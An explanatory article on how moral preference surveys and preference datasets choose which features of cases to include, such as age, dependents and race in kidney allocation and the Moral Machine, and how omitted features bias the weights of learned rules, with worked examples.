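# Which features moral surveys and preference datasets leave out, and the value judgments behind the choice

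## How moral preference surveys work and where designers make choices

Moral preference elicitation is a way to infer what people value by asking them to judge moral cases, often to guide an automated system. Researchers have used it to study how people would allocate donor organs, distribute donated food and program self-driving cars. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) define a moral preference as a view about the right thing to do when the choice could seriously harm other people, which distinguishes it from what someone would like for themselves.

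In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Respondents were shown 28 pairs of patients. In one pair, Patient A is 30 years old, had five alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis, and has skin cancer in remission. Patient B is 70, had one drink a month, and has no other major health problems. Respondents were given only those three facts about each patient. They were not told whether either patient had children, a criminal record or a job, how long each had waited, or how many years each could expect to live with the new kidney.

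People care about facts of that kind but disagree about which ones matter. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the US public about kidney allocation. Many wanted to count a patient's dependents, while some thought that would be unfair to people without children. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of those six said more information about the patients might change their decision.

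### From features to answers

A *feature* (survey researchers also say "attribute") is a fact about a case that the designer can vary, and a survey's feature list is the set of features it varies. Freedman and colleagues drew up their list by asking 100 other people which facts a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and which it ought not to. They kept the three most popular categories: age, health problems that people generally see as controllable, and other health problems. They dropped dependents, which came fourth with 18 mentions, compared with 44 for third place.

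The designer must fix, leave unstated or bar every feature that is not on the list. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) varied two features of kidney patients, life expectancy after the transplant and number of dependents. To limit what people might assume, they fixed age by telling respondents that every patient was 40. They also said that the transplants were likely to succeed and that the patient who went without would probably live less than a year. They did not mention drinking habits or criminal records.

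The designer then combines feature values into scenarios, each a described case that a respondent judges. Three features with two values each make eight possible patients and 28 pairs, so Freedman and colleagues could show every pair to everyone. Longer lists of features make too many pairs for that. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, described US presidential candidates by eight features, which gave 186,624 possible candidates, but their 311 respondents rated only 3,466 profiles. They could estimate each feature's effect on people's choices because they ran a conjoint experiment, a survey that varies many features at random at once. The designer must still decide which combinations to allow. In a second experiment, on immigration, the same team excluded some combinations, such as a research scientist with no formal education, as too unrealistic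 to judge.

Designers also decide which answers to allow. Freedman and colleagues used a forced choice, which requires respondents to pick one option, with no "treat them equally", "undecided" or "neither". Chan and colleagues did too, and in every pair they gave one patient more years to live and the other more dependents. They scored each respondent by the percentage of choices that favoured life expectancy. Someone who thought both facts irrelevant and picked at random would score about 50%, as would someone who cared about both equally.

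Wording, order and presentation can also change people's answers even when the content of the question stays the same, an effect called framing. Freedman and colleagues guarded against one form of it by reversing the position of the two patients for half of their respondents. In a test in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were on a scale from 1 to 100. Their ratings for two wordings of the same request differed by 17.7 points on average. The test used only two pairs of requests and found a statistically significant effect in one of them, so it is evidence that wording can matter but a poor estimate of how much.

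Freedman and colleagues caution that workers on Mechanical Turk may not represent the general public. Dropout narrows the group further. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had 1,410 participants compare kidney patients on eight features in up to five sessions. They analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Even these participants changed their answer to an identical question 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved harder trade-offs. A survey with an ideal feature list would still contain this kind of noise.

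### From answers to scores

To predict choices that nobody has made yet, researchers usually fit a score to the choices they have. Write a patient as a list of numbers x, one number per feature, and give each feature a weight β. The linear score is the weighted sum:

u(x) = β·x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

A fact that is off the feature list has no x and therefore no weight. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into the chance that a respondent chooses A over B:

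P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to 1.

For the two patients at the start, each feature equals 1 for the less favoured value (aged 70, five drinks a day, skin cancer) and 0 otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that the fitted weights are −2.4 for age, −2.0 for drinking and −1.2 for cancer. Patient A then scores −2.0 − 1.2 = −3.2 and patient B scores −2.4. The difference is −0.8, so P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(0.8)), or about 0.31. The model predicts that roughly three in ten respondents would give the kidney to patient A, the younger patient. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a separate score to each of their eight patients, without assuming that a patient's score is the sum of feature weights, and those scores imply a probability of about 0.34 for this pair.

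The weights in a score of this kind can represent a respondent who wants to hold past misbehaviour against a patient, as Keswani and colleagues point out, so using one does not commit anyone to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. But the linear form is restrictive because each additional year or child must count the same. In Keswani and colleagues' twenty interviews, ten people used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years, because they had learned that this was the average life expectancy on dialysis. Bradley–Terry also assumes that the relative odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when a third option is added, as the slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* course explain.

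Conjoint researchers tend to report a different quantity, the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the average change in the chance that respondents choose a profile (one described patient, candidate or immigrant) when one feature changes, taken over the other features as the survey distributed them. In symbols close to those of Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, the AMCE of changing feature j from the value ℓ₀ to the value ℓ is:

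AMCE = E[ Ȳ(ℓ, A₋ⱼ) − Ȳ(ℓ₀, A₋ⱼ) ]

Here A₋ⱼ is the features other than j, and Ȳ(ℓ, A₋ⱼ) is the probability that respondents choose a profile with value ℓ on feature j and values A₋ⱼ on the rest, averaged over respondents and competing profiles. E is the average over A₋ⱼ, in the proportions the designer set. If the designer randomises every feature independently, the estimate is the share of profiles with ℓ that respondents chose minus the share of profiles with ℓ₀ that they chose, which requires no model of how people reason.

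Those proportions can change the results considerably. In the immigration experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues found that doctors had an advantage of 22 percentage points over janitors among immigrants with no plans to look for work. Among immigrants who already had a contract with an employer, the advantage was 7 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. If a survey used only these two job plans, the average advantage would be 14.5 points with equal numbers of each, and 8.5 points with nine contract-holders for every person without plans, even though respondents' preferences would be the same in both cases. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend giving every combination equal weight unless there is a strong reason not to, and say that researchers should always state and justify the proportions they used.

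### Pooling the answers and using them

Freedman and colleagues pooled all 8,092 comparisons into one set of scores. A follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), points out that an algorithm that ranks patients by those scores will always put the top profile ahead of the one below it, however many respondents disagreed. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) instead learned a model of each respondent's preferences, combined these into a summary model, and applied a voting rule to the options in each new dilemma. With either method, pooling the answers cannot recover what participants truly judge if the options are not properly represented, as *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) warns.

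The last step is to apply the scores to decisions. Freedman and colleagues used theirs in a simulated kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They used the scores only to break ties between solutions that achieved the largest possible number of transplants. Without the scores, patients of every type found a match about 62% of the time. With them, the most favoured type (aged 30, one drink a month, otherwise healthy) found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Noothigattu and colleagues object to using the scores as weights at all, since a 90% chance that people prefer a young patient does not make that patient nine times as valuable. The objection is fair in principle, but it made little practical difference in these simulations, because other weights with the same ranking produced nearly the same matches.

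### Describing values and setting standards

A descriptive claim is about what a group of people values. Freedman and colleagues' respondents chose the most favoured patient in 94% of the comparisons that included that patient, which is a descriptive finding about 289 people, three features and one form of question. A normative claim is about what ought to be done, such as the claim that a transplant programme ought to put such patients first. Survey data cannot establish a normative claim without a further premise about why these people's choices should settle the matter.

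Noothigattu and colleagues argue that because ethicists have not agreed on the true moral principles, a machine that has to decide can fall back on an aggregate of people's opinions. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, reply in effect that preferences often reflect existing bias and inequality, so there is no reason to expect that aggregating them will produce justice.

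The same dataset often serves both to study how people judge and to decide what a machine should do. The Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare, began as a study of people's judgments. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported the results and added that policymakers need not follow public opinion. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18 million comparisons from the same site, starting from the idea that such data could serve "not just to understand people, but also to automate decisions". Developers similarly use preference datasets, which are collections of human judgments about AI outputs, to train or test models. People compare two AI answers, and the one they prefer becomes the one the model should learn to give.

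The features a survey should include depend on what the researcher wants to claim. Freedman and colleagues left out race, which most of their participants thought was an unacceptable basis for priority. That is a sound reason in a study meant to inform allocation policy, but a study of whether people discriminate by race would have to include it.

### Why some selection is unavoidable

A feature list can't be empty, because respondents who know nothing about two patients have nothing to compare. It can't be complete either, because there is no end to the facts about a person that somebody might think relevant, and people can take in only so many at once. According to Hainmueller and colleagues, respondents given too few features use them to guess at the missing ones, while those given too many may stop reading after the first line or two. In research on consumer choice, judgment begins to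 suffer at about ten features, but Hainmueller and colleagues doubt that anyone knows whether that figure applies to political questions, and it may differ again for moral ones.

Every survey has to leave something out. According to Stanford's slides, designers also have to make choices throughout the process, from whom to ask to when to override the answers, and can only decide whether to make them consciously and openly. A particular feature list should therefore be judged by whether its selection was justified, disclosed and tested. Freedman and colleagues gave a reason for their cut and published the counts behind it, so a reader who thinks dependents should have been kept can see how they were excluded. Their simulations tested different weights for the eight patients but used the same three features throughout.

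## Choosing the list of features

Some research teams write the feature list themselves, usually borrowing from earlier studies. Others ask the public in surveys or interviews what to put on it.

### A list written by the designers

The Moral Machine is the best-known case of researchers choosing the list of features themselves. Awad and colleagues launched the site in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each scenario showed a self-driving car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, and visitors clicked on the one they preferred. The team varied nine features. Three described the situation: whether the car stayed on course or swerved, whether it put passengers or pedestrians at risk, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The other six described the victims: humans or pets, many or few, men or women, young or old, fit or less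 fit, and of higher or lower social status.

A session had 13 scenarios. Twelve tested the six features of the victims, two for each feature, and one was entirely random. The three situational features varied at random throughout. To test age, the software put the same number of characters on each side and matched every character with an older or younger one of the same sex. The team counted 1,421,927 combinations of characters and 18 possible situations for each, or about 26 million scenarios.

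The team also had to decide how to depict each feature on screen, using the software's 20 characters. For fitness, the software contrasted athletes with a "large man" and "large woman", so a feature that sounds like health was mostly about body size. For social status, Awad and colleagues sort characters in their supplement into three levels of "social value", with a homeless person and a criminal at the bottom, an ordinary man and woman in the middle, and executives, doctors and a pregnant woman at the top. In a footnote, they say that these levels describe widespread perceptions and that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others. The main article's analysis of social status compares only executives with homeless people. It describes criminals, doctors and pregnant women as extra characters, unconnected to the nine features, who were included mostly to keep the scenarios from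 getting repetitive. That understates their role, since the software also used them to build the social-value scenarios.

In *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019), Jaques criticizes the ranking itself, asking why a businessperson should count for more than someone with no stated occupation, who might be a teacher. Jaques also objects to the single category of "criminal", which would cover a person convicted of using marijuana. Jaques points out that such a person is much more likely to be a person of colour than white, although white people use drugs at higher rates. The label may therefore bring race into a survey that doesn't mention it.

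Among the nine features, Awad and colleagues found the strongest preferences for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The average marginal component effect for age was 0.49, which means visitors spared the young about three times in four. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over large people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. The team also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. The preference for sparing was strongest for the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The criminal ranked below the dog and above only the cat.

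Awad and colleagues suggest that the three strongest of the nine preferences they measured could be building blocks for machine ethics, or at least topics that policymakers have to consider. But no character was a parent of young children or the only carer for an elderly relative, so nobody can tell from the data whether visitors would have cared more about these responsibilities than about age.

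### What the team said about race and nationality

Race and nationality are not among the nine features. Awad and colleagues do not mention either when they list the study's simplifications in the article's discussion. They do note that the scenarios had no uncertainty about who would die or what kind of person each character was, and that no victim was a relative or spouse of the respondent.

At a seminar held by the Knight Science Journalism fellowship programme in November 2017, the journalist Teresa Carr asked Awad where the team drew the line, because a survey that includes gender and social status could easily go on to include race. Awad replied that two psychologists and two anthropologists on the team had picked the features because earlier psychological studies had used them (Knight Science Journalism, 2017). His reply explains where the list came from, but not why it left out race.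 Psychologists have studied racial bias for decades, so precedent would have allowed race too.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the project's timeline. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza recall that two Harvard specialists in cross-cultural research joined after the site had begun to collect data. If those were the anthropologists Awad meant, they can't have shaped the original list.

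A 2018 commentary in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, said the team was right to leave out race and nationality because "we don't pander to all prejudices".

### Asking the public for the list

Freedman and colleagues wanted to keep their own views out of the kidney study, so they first asked 100 people to each name four facts about patients that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers then independently sorted the answers into categories. According to the thesis behind the study, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (Freedman, 2017), they disagreed mainly because some categories appeared partway through the sorting and only one researcher was using them.

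The team removed facts that the existing algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility between patient and donor, and every category that more people wanted to exclude than include. Eight categories remained. Eighty people wanted to count age and 10 did not. The split was 53 to 5 for controllable health, 44 to 9 for other health problems, 18 to 5 for dependents and 9 to 4 for criminal record. Expected future life, contribution to society and attitude each had fewer than ten supporters. The team kept only the top three categories because support dropped sharply after third place.

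Counting mentions is flawed because it measures how easily a fact comes to mind. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps 30 people would have agreed to count criminal records if asked directly, but that few would think of crime in a survey about health policy. They also admit that giving age as an example in the instructions probably encouraged people to name it. Among people who mentioned dependents, 78% supported counting them, almost as high as the 83% support for counting general health among those who mentioned it. Waiting time is not among the eight categories, although most people in later interviews about kidneys wanted to count it. Perhaps the researchers discarded it because the existing system already covered it.

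They then reduced each category to two values. The younger patient was 30 and not 20, so that a young heavy drinker would not also be breaking the law. Alcohol stood for controllable health, and skin cancer in remission stood for everything else. The 289 respondents in the main survey produced these results for the eight possible patients:

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Learned score |
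|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
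| 70 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Each learned score p is the exponential of the Bradley–Terry score u, so the chance that a respondent chooses A over B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). For the second and third patients in the table, the chance of choosing the light drinker with cancer is 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103), or about 70%. Freedman and colleagues warn that this result might not hold for other examples, such as soft drinks and a cancer that is not in remission, so it does not establish that people care more about behaviour than about other aspects of health.

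Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, also began with an open question, but followed it with a survey that asked directly about 30 features. In June 2020 they asked 525 UK residents what a doctor should consider when there are too few ventilators for COVID-19 patients, and what it would be wrong to consider. Respondents most often said a doctor should consider age (81%), followed by general health (73%), the prospect of recovery (72%) and dependents (36%). They most often said it would be wrong to consider race (56%), followed by gender (45%) and economic status (41%), and 19% said it would be wrong to consider age.

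Later that year, 505 other people rated the 30 features from +3 (should count strongly in favour of the patient) to −3 (strongly against). These are some of the averages:

| The patient… | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| will die very soon without a ventilator | 2.02 |
| is pregnant | 1.98 |
| has waited a long time | 1.66 |
| caught COVID-19 while treating COVID-19 patients | 1.44 |
| has several dependents | 1.06 |
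| is older | 0.47 |
| is in a minority race | 0.40 |
| is female | 0.28 |
| is obese | 0.12 |
| committed a serious but non-violent crime | −0.03 |
| has a lower chance of surviving even with treatment | −0.21 |
| caught COVID-19 through needless risks | −0.41 |
| committed a violent crime | −0.65 |

Only 3% of people in the first survey mentioned pregnancy, but 86% in the second said it should count in the patient's favour. If Chan and colleagues had stopped after the open question and kept the most popular answers, they would have lost the feature with the second-highest rating. They would also have misjudged age. Most people mentioned it in the first survey, but when the second asked about a patient who was older than the other, only 21% counted age against the older patient, and the average rating was slightly in that patient's favour.

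In the first survey, 24 people wanted to consider criminal history and 28 thought that would be wrong. The researchers suspected that the two groups had different crimes in mind, so the second survey split the feature into violent and non-violent offences. Respondents treated the two kinds of offence quite differently, as the table shows.

A list copied from experts would also have left out some features. The British Medical Association's guidance on ventilators lists factors for doctors to consider, such as the chance of survival, frailty and whether the patient is an essential worker. It does not include whether the patient has dependents, which 57% of respondents wanted to count in a patient's favour.

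### What interviews add

People can agree that a feature matters but disagree about why. When Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty people about allocating kidneys, most wanted to count time on the waiting list. Some took it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and others thought that people should get their turn. Similarly, some interviewees used past drinking and smoking to predict whether a patient would look after the new kidney, while others wanted to hold patients responsible for those past habits. A survey that gives each patient one number for drinking can't separate these two views, which lead to different judgments about a patient who has since quit.

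The interviews also raised doubts about how the features were measured. Three people cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Two said that dependents mattered only if they were young. A linear score based on the number of dependents would misdescribe all five, and a linear score based on waiting time would misdescribe the people who ignored waiting time below a threshold.

Keswani and colleagues built one of their questions from what each interviewee had told them. They picked two features that the person had called relevant and generated a pair of patients who differed only on those, with one feature favouring each patient. Nobody had to choose based on features they considered irrelevant, but different people answered different questions, which makes their answers harder to pool.

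Health economists run similar surveys, called discrete choice experiments, and often hold interviews or focus groups to find out which features to vary. Interviews usually turn up more features than a survey can include, so someone still has to shorten the list and choose the wording. Twenty interviews are also too few to show how common each view is.

### Are the reasons for leaving a feature out any good?

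**Moral irrelevance** is the most natural reason to leave a feature out, as with shirt colour in a kidney survey. As with race in the kidney study, this reason is sound when the survey will set a rule, but weaker when the aim is to learn how people judge, because people can be influenced by features they think should not matter.

*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports that 585,531 Moral Machine visitors, after finishing their scenarios, used sliders to say how much each of the nine features should matter. Their scenario choices had favoured people of high status over people of low status, but the most common slider answer was to treat them equally. A designer who had asked only for principles, and then dropped status as irrelevant, would have missed this difference.

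Including a feature that people consider irrelevant can even help check a study's results against earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues included the number of hours a patient would work after the transplant partly because people in earlier studies had given it little or no weight. Most interviewees also ignored it, which suggested that the new results were in line with the old ones.

Anti-discrimination law restricts what hospitals, employers and manufacturers may do. A legal ban on using race in a decision is not in itself a ban on asking volunteers about it, because a hypothetical question does not allocate anything. The law also does little to explain which features designers have chosen. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects age, sex, disability and pregnancy as well as race, and German guidelines for automated driving rule out distinctions based on personal features such as age. A designer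 who followed either consistently would have to drop several of the Moral Machine's features.

**Harm** depends heavily on the setting. Asking which of two people should die because of their race could distress respondents and insult the people described by treating the matter as open. The Moral Machine was an especially risky place to ask. Awad and Dsouza modelled it on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing, and popular livestreamers played it for their audiences. At the end of a session, visitors saw which character they had spared most and which they had sacrificed most, and could post the summary to a social network. With race on the list, the site would have produced shareable racial rankings. A closed study with a few hundred paid adults, a warning beforehand and an explanation afterwards would carry much less risk. But the site did produce shareable results about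 homeless people and large people, so the team must have either thought those harms were smaller or not thought about them.

Respondent fatigue limits the number of features a survey can include, but it doesn't determine which ones to drop, so it can't explain why designers included fitness and left out race. Designers can also get around this limit by giving different respondents different subsets of a long list.

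**Statistical power**, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, is a better reason for leaving out features in some designs than in others. Freedman and colleagues showed every participant every pair of patients, so a fourth two-valued feature would have doubled the number of patients to 16 and raised the number of pairs from 28 to 120. With the same 8,092 comparisons, each pair would have received about 67 answers instead of 289. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest adding criminal record with a larger sample.

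Awad and colleagues say that the sample a survey needs grows exponentially with every added feature. This is true for studying every combination of features but not for estimating average effects, because in a conjoint experiment one answer can carry information about several features at once. The Moral Machine also had enough data to add a feature. Each feature of the victims was the subject of two of the 13 scenarios in a session, which comes to roughly 6.1 million decisions per feature. With a seventh such feature and sessions two scenarios longer, the same total number of decisions would still have given each feature about 5.3 million. Statistical power would have been a problem only in the smallest national samples. The smallest in the main comparison had 101 respondents, or about 200 decisions per feature if each respondent finished one session.

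**Fear of a repugnant result** seems to be the concern in the commentary in The Conversation. But measuring a prejudice does not oblige anyone to act on it. Awad told Inside Science, a news service, that experts "don't have to cater to the public's interest", especially where they find the public's preferences problematic. If that is right, it applies to race as much as to status. The fear is more reasonable when a system learns directly from people's answers and nobody checks what it has learned. Freedman and colleagues give this reason for leaving race out, since their algorithm might otherwise have learned to use it. They add that subtler forms of bias could still get in.

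### Why bar race and include sex, body size or status?

The best defence of treating race differently is that hardly anyone argues publicly for allocating kidneys or steering cars by race, so a question about it would inform no decision and could still do harm. Questions about sex or occupation can inform a real policy debate, because people do argue for favouring some groups on those grounds. Some people still defend the old maxim "women and children first", and about two-thirds of respondents in the ventilator survey wanted to favour health workers who had caught COVID-19 from patients. Race is also harder to ask about in an international survey, because people in 233 countries and territories can all recognise a child or an old woman but do not divide humanity into the same races.

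The opposing argument is that the public does not distinguish so sharply between race and sex. In the open question that Chan and colleagues asked, 56% named race as something it would be wrong to consider, while 45% named gender and 41% named economic status. In the second survey, more than three-quarters said that being female should count neither for nor against a person, and more than three-quarters said the same about being in a minority race. On this view, designers should treat race and sex alike, leaving out both if they omit whatever most people reject, or including both if they want to measure prejudices.

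Including body size is even harder to defend. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought obesity was relevant because it affects how well surgery goes, but that reason does not apply to choosing which pedestrian a car should hit. The Moral Machine left out nationality as well as race, although the practical difficulty with racial categories does not apply to nationality.

The case against the Moral Machine's list is stronger on consistency. That doesn't mean the list should have included race, because the risk of harm on a viral website is a real reason to leave it out. But the same reason counts against including the homeless person and the criminal. The team could have defended its list more easily if it had dropped those characters and body size from the public site and studied them, along with race, in a smaller and more controlled experiment.

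### Three policies for a sensitive feature

A designer can decide **never to ask** about the feature. This takes little effort, spares respondents an offensive question, and keeps the feature's own label out of any system trained on the answers. But if people would discriminate by race when they could, the study can't show it, and a reader may wrongly conclude that they wouldn't. The policy also gives designers a lot of unexamined power, since nobody can use the results to argue that it was wrong to leave the feature out.

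The designer can also **ask about a feature but bar it from the rule**. With a linear score, this means fitting a weight for the feature with the others, then setting it to zero before the system makes any decisions. Researchers learn how much the feature influences people, and the system does not use it directly. Freedman leans toward this option for criminal records, suggesting they might be worth studying even if the final rule never uses them. Freedman would also let policymakers exclude traits that attract bias, such as race.

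This policy needs somebody with the authority to overrule respondents, and that person's judgment becomes part of the result. Freedman writes that "morality is not determined by popular vote". The policy also still exposes respondents to the question, which may harm them. And other people may ignore the prohibition once the data are public. Awad and colleagues released their data to other researchers, and Noothigattu and colleagues had already built a decision system from the site's comparisons.

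The designer can also **ask people whether the feature should count at all**. Freedman and colleagues used an open question, and Chan and colleagues used ratings. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) let people choose equal treatment. The answers show directly what people think a rule should contain, and people can reject a feature without picking a victim.

Respondents can easily give a socially acceptable answer when a survey asks how much a feature should count. More than 75% of respondents rated minority race at zero, yet the average was 0.40, so the rest must have averaged more than 1.6 in favour of minority patients. This is some evidence against a designer who expects only hostility, but it does not show that the same people would favour a minority patient, or even treat one equally, when choosing between two described individuals. Chan and colleagues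 make this point about disability, noting that people who said it should count neither way might still choose against a disabled patient in a direct comparison.

Whoever chooses the list also has to decide how much agreement is enough to include a feature. Freedman and colleagues included a feature only if more people were for it than against it and it ranked in the top three. Criminal record met the first condition but not the second. Respondents to the ventilator survey were almost evenly split on obesity, with 50% neutral, 25% in favour and 25% against, so a simple majority rule would give no stable answer.

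When a study only describes how people judge, asking about a feature is usually better than leaving it out, provided the researchers can limit the harm. If the study will set a rule, it makes sense to start by asking people whether the feature should count, and to use a comparison survey to check whether they follow their own principles. Never asking makes most sense where no one seriously defends counting the feature, the setting is public, and the answers feed directly into an automated system.

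### Asking which features matter is also a survey

Even when the public chooses the features, the designer still has to write the question, decide whom to ask and how many answers to allow, and sort the replies. Both open surveys gave age as an example in their instructions, and age came first in both. Neither survey can show whether age would have come first without the example. Running another survey to choose the example would not solve this, because every survey needs instructions that someone has to write.

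In practice, researchers stop the regress by borrowing features from earlier work. Awad says the Moral Machine's list came from earlier psychology research. Keswani and colleagues began with open questions, then prompted interviewees with features inspired by earlier work on kidneys, including that of Freedman and colleagues. These prompts brought back dependents and criminal record, which Freedman's team had cut. Borrowing can restore a feature that an earlier study dropped, but it can also repeat earlier omissions, because researchers are unlikely to prompt people about something no earlier study considered.

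No starting point is neutral, but methods with different weaknesses can correct one another. Open questions can bring up features the researchers had not thought of, and a fixed list can remind people of features they had forgotten, as happened with pregnancy. Interviews can show that people mean different things by the same word. They can also change people's minds. Four of the twenty interviewees revised their view of whether a feature mattered while talking it through, so the list would have depended on whether it used their first or last answers.

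Some people object to having a list at all. Ten of the 525 people in the first ventilator survey refused to name any feature that a doctor should consider, and five of them explained that picking one would be unfair or discriminatory. The survey had asked for five features, and Chan and colleagues think that more people might have refused if it had encouraged them to consider whether any feature should count.

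## What an omitted feature does to the answers and to the learned rule

Suppose a hospital wants a rule for choosing between two kidney patients, and a designer surveys people about patients of different ages. Many respondents would also care whether a patient has dependent children. The designer can leave that factor out of the rule in four ways, and the weight the rule gives to age can differ a lot among them, because respondents had different things in mind when they answered.

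### Four ways to leave a feature out

The designer can tell respondents that neither patient has children, much as Chan and colleagues told theirs that every patient was 40. Respondents who accept this compare the patients on the remaining facts. Because neither patient ever has children, the answers don't show how much having children matters, and the learned rule has no weight for it. Strictly, the other weights apply only to the situation described. For example, some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed cared only about young dependents, so a weight for dependents measured with 40-year-old patients might be wrong for 70-year-olds.

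If a survey doesn't mention children, respondents either don't think about them or guess who has them. A 35-year-old is more likely than a 75-year-old to have a child at home, so someone who cares about children may choose the 35-year-old partly for that reason. The researcher has only the ages and the choices, so the weight for age reflects the whole preference, including the part that was about children.

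A survey might tell respondents which patients have children, but the analyst might then leave that feature out of the model to keep it simple, or because the hospital's records lack the information. Respondents' choices then reflect both age and children, but the fitted scores use only age. If younger patients in the survey had children more often, the model attributes part of the effect of having children to age. If children were equally common at every age, their effect looks like random inconsistency in the respondents' answers. Choosing better questions may not help much. In computer simulations, Keswani and colleagues tested active learning, in which an algorithm picks each new question based on how informative it expects the answer to be. When the model was a poor match for the simulated respondent, for example because the two used different features, active learning did about as well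 as asking random questions.

Respondents again know who has children. The analyst fits a weight for children, then sets it to zero before the hospital uses the rule. Because children had a separate weight during fitting, the weight for age reflects age alone.

### A zero that nobody voted for

In a linear score, an omitted feature adds nothing to any patient's total, as if its weight were zero. If one survey leaves out whether patients have children, and another includes it but every respondent decides that it should not count, both fitted rules give equal scores to two patients who differ only in whether they have children. Only the second rule reflects a public judgment that children should not count, because respondents to the first survey were never asked.

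Some features get zero weight because respondents consider them irrelevant, as most of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees did with a patient's working hours. The rule that Freedman and colleagues learned gives no weight to dependents because the researchers cut that category from their list. Someone who saw only the two sets of weights could not tell whether respondents or researchers were responsible for each zero.

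Giving zero weight to whether someone has children is not a neutral default. It is the position of people who think that counting children would be unfair to the childless. Leaving the feature out adopts their position without measuring how many people hold it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose every respondent gives a weight of 0.5 to being younger and 1.0 to having dependent children, and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. If respondents are told that neither patient has children, the younger patient's score is 0.5 higher, and respondents choose that patient 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 62% of the time.

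Now suppose the survey doesn't mention children. Respondents guess that 60% of younger patients and 10% of older patients have them, and they give each patient credit in proportion to that chance. The younger patient's lead becomes:

0.5 + 1.0 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.0

Respondents now choose the younger patient 73% of the time. The researcher fits a weight of 1.0 for age, which is twice the true figure, and has no weight for children. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In general:

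learned weight = true weight + (weight of the omitted feature × difference in what people assume about it)

The bias can also run the other way. If the omitted fact were that a patient cares for a frail spouse, with the same weight of 1.0, and respondents guessed that this was true of 5% of younger and 65% of older patients, the weight for being younger would be estimated as 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Respondents would appear to slightly favor older patients even though they actually favor younger ones.

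The hospital now applies the rule to an older patient who has children and a younger one who has none. Respondents who knew this would score the older patient at 1.0 and the younger at 0.5, and would choose the older patient 62% of the time. The learned rule scores the younger patient at 1.0 and the older at 0, so the hospital gives the kidney to the younger patient. The rule predicts that 73% of people would agree.

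How often this happens depends on whether the guesses were right. If they were, the younger patient is childless and the older one has children in 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of pairs with one patient of each age. If 30% of each group actually have children, the figure is 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%. Ties are a more common failure. Even if the guesses were right, exactly one patient has children in 48% of pairs of younger patients. The rule cannot choose between them, although respondents would pick the parent 73% of the time.

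The same invented respondents produce different weights for age depending on how the designer leaves children out:

| What the designer does about children | Weight for being younger | Weight for children |
|---|---|---|
| States that neither patient has any | 0.50 | none |
| Does not mention them | 1.00 | none |
| Shows them, equally common at both ages, then drops them from the model | 0.45 | none |
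| Shows them on 60% of younger and 10% of older patients, then drops them from the model | 0.93 | none |
| Shows them, fits a weight, then bars it | 0.50 | 1.00, set to zero |

The 0.45 is slightly too low because the model has no feature for children, so choices made because of children act as noise, which shrinks the weights toward zero.

The rule passes over the older parent in every row because it has no weight for children. An inflated weight for age causes a separate error, which can change decisions even between patients without children. Suppose light drinking has a true weight of 0.8 and respondents infer nothing about children from it. If neither patient has children, the rule should choose an older light drinker over a younger heavy drinker, by 0.8 to 0.5. With an age weight of 1.0, it chooses the younger patient instead.

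### What respondents infer from the facts they are given

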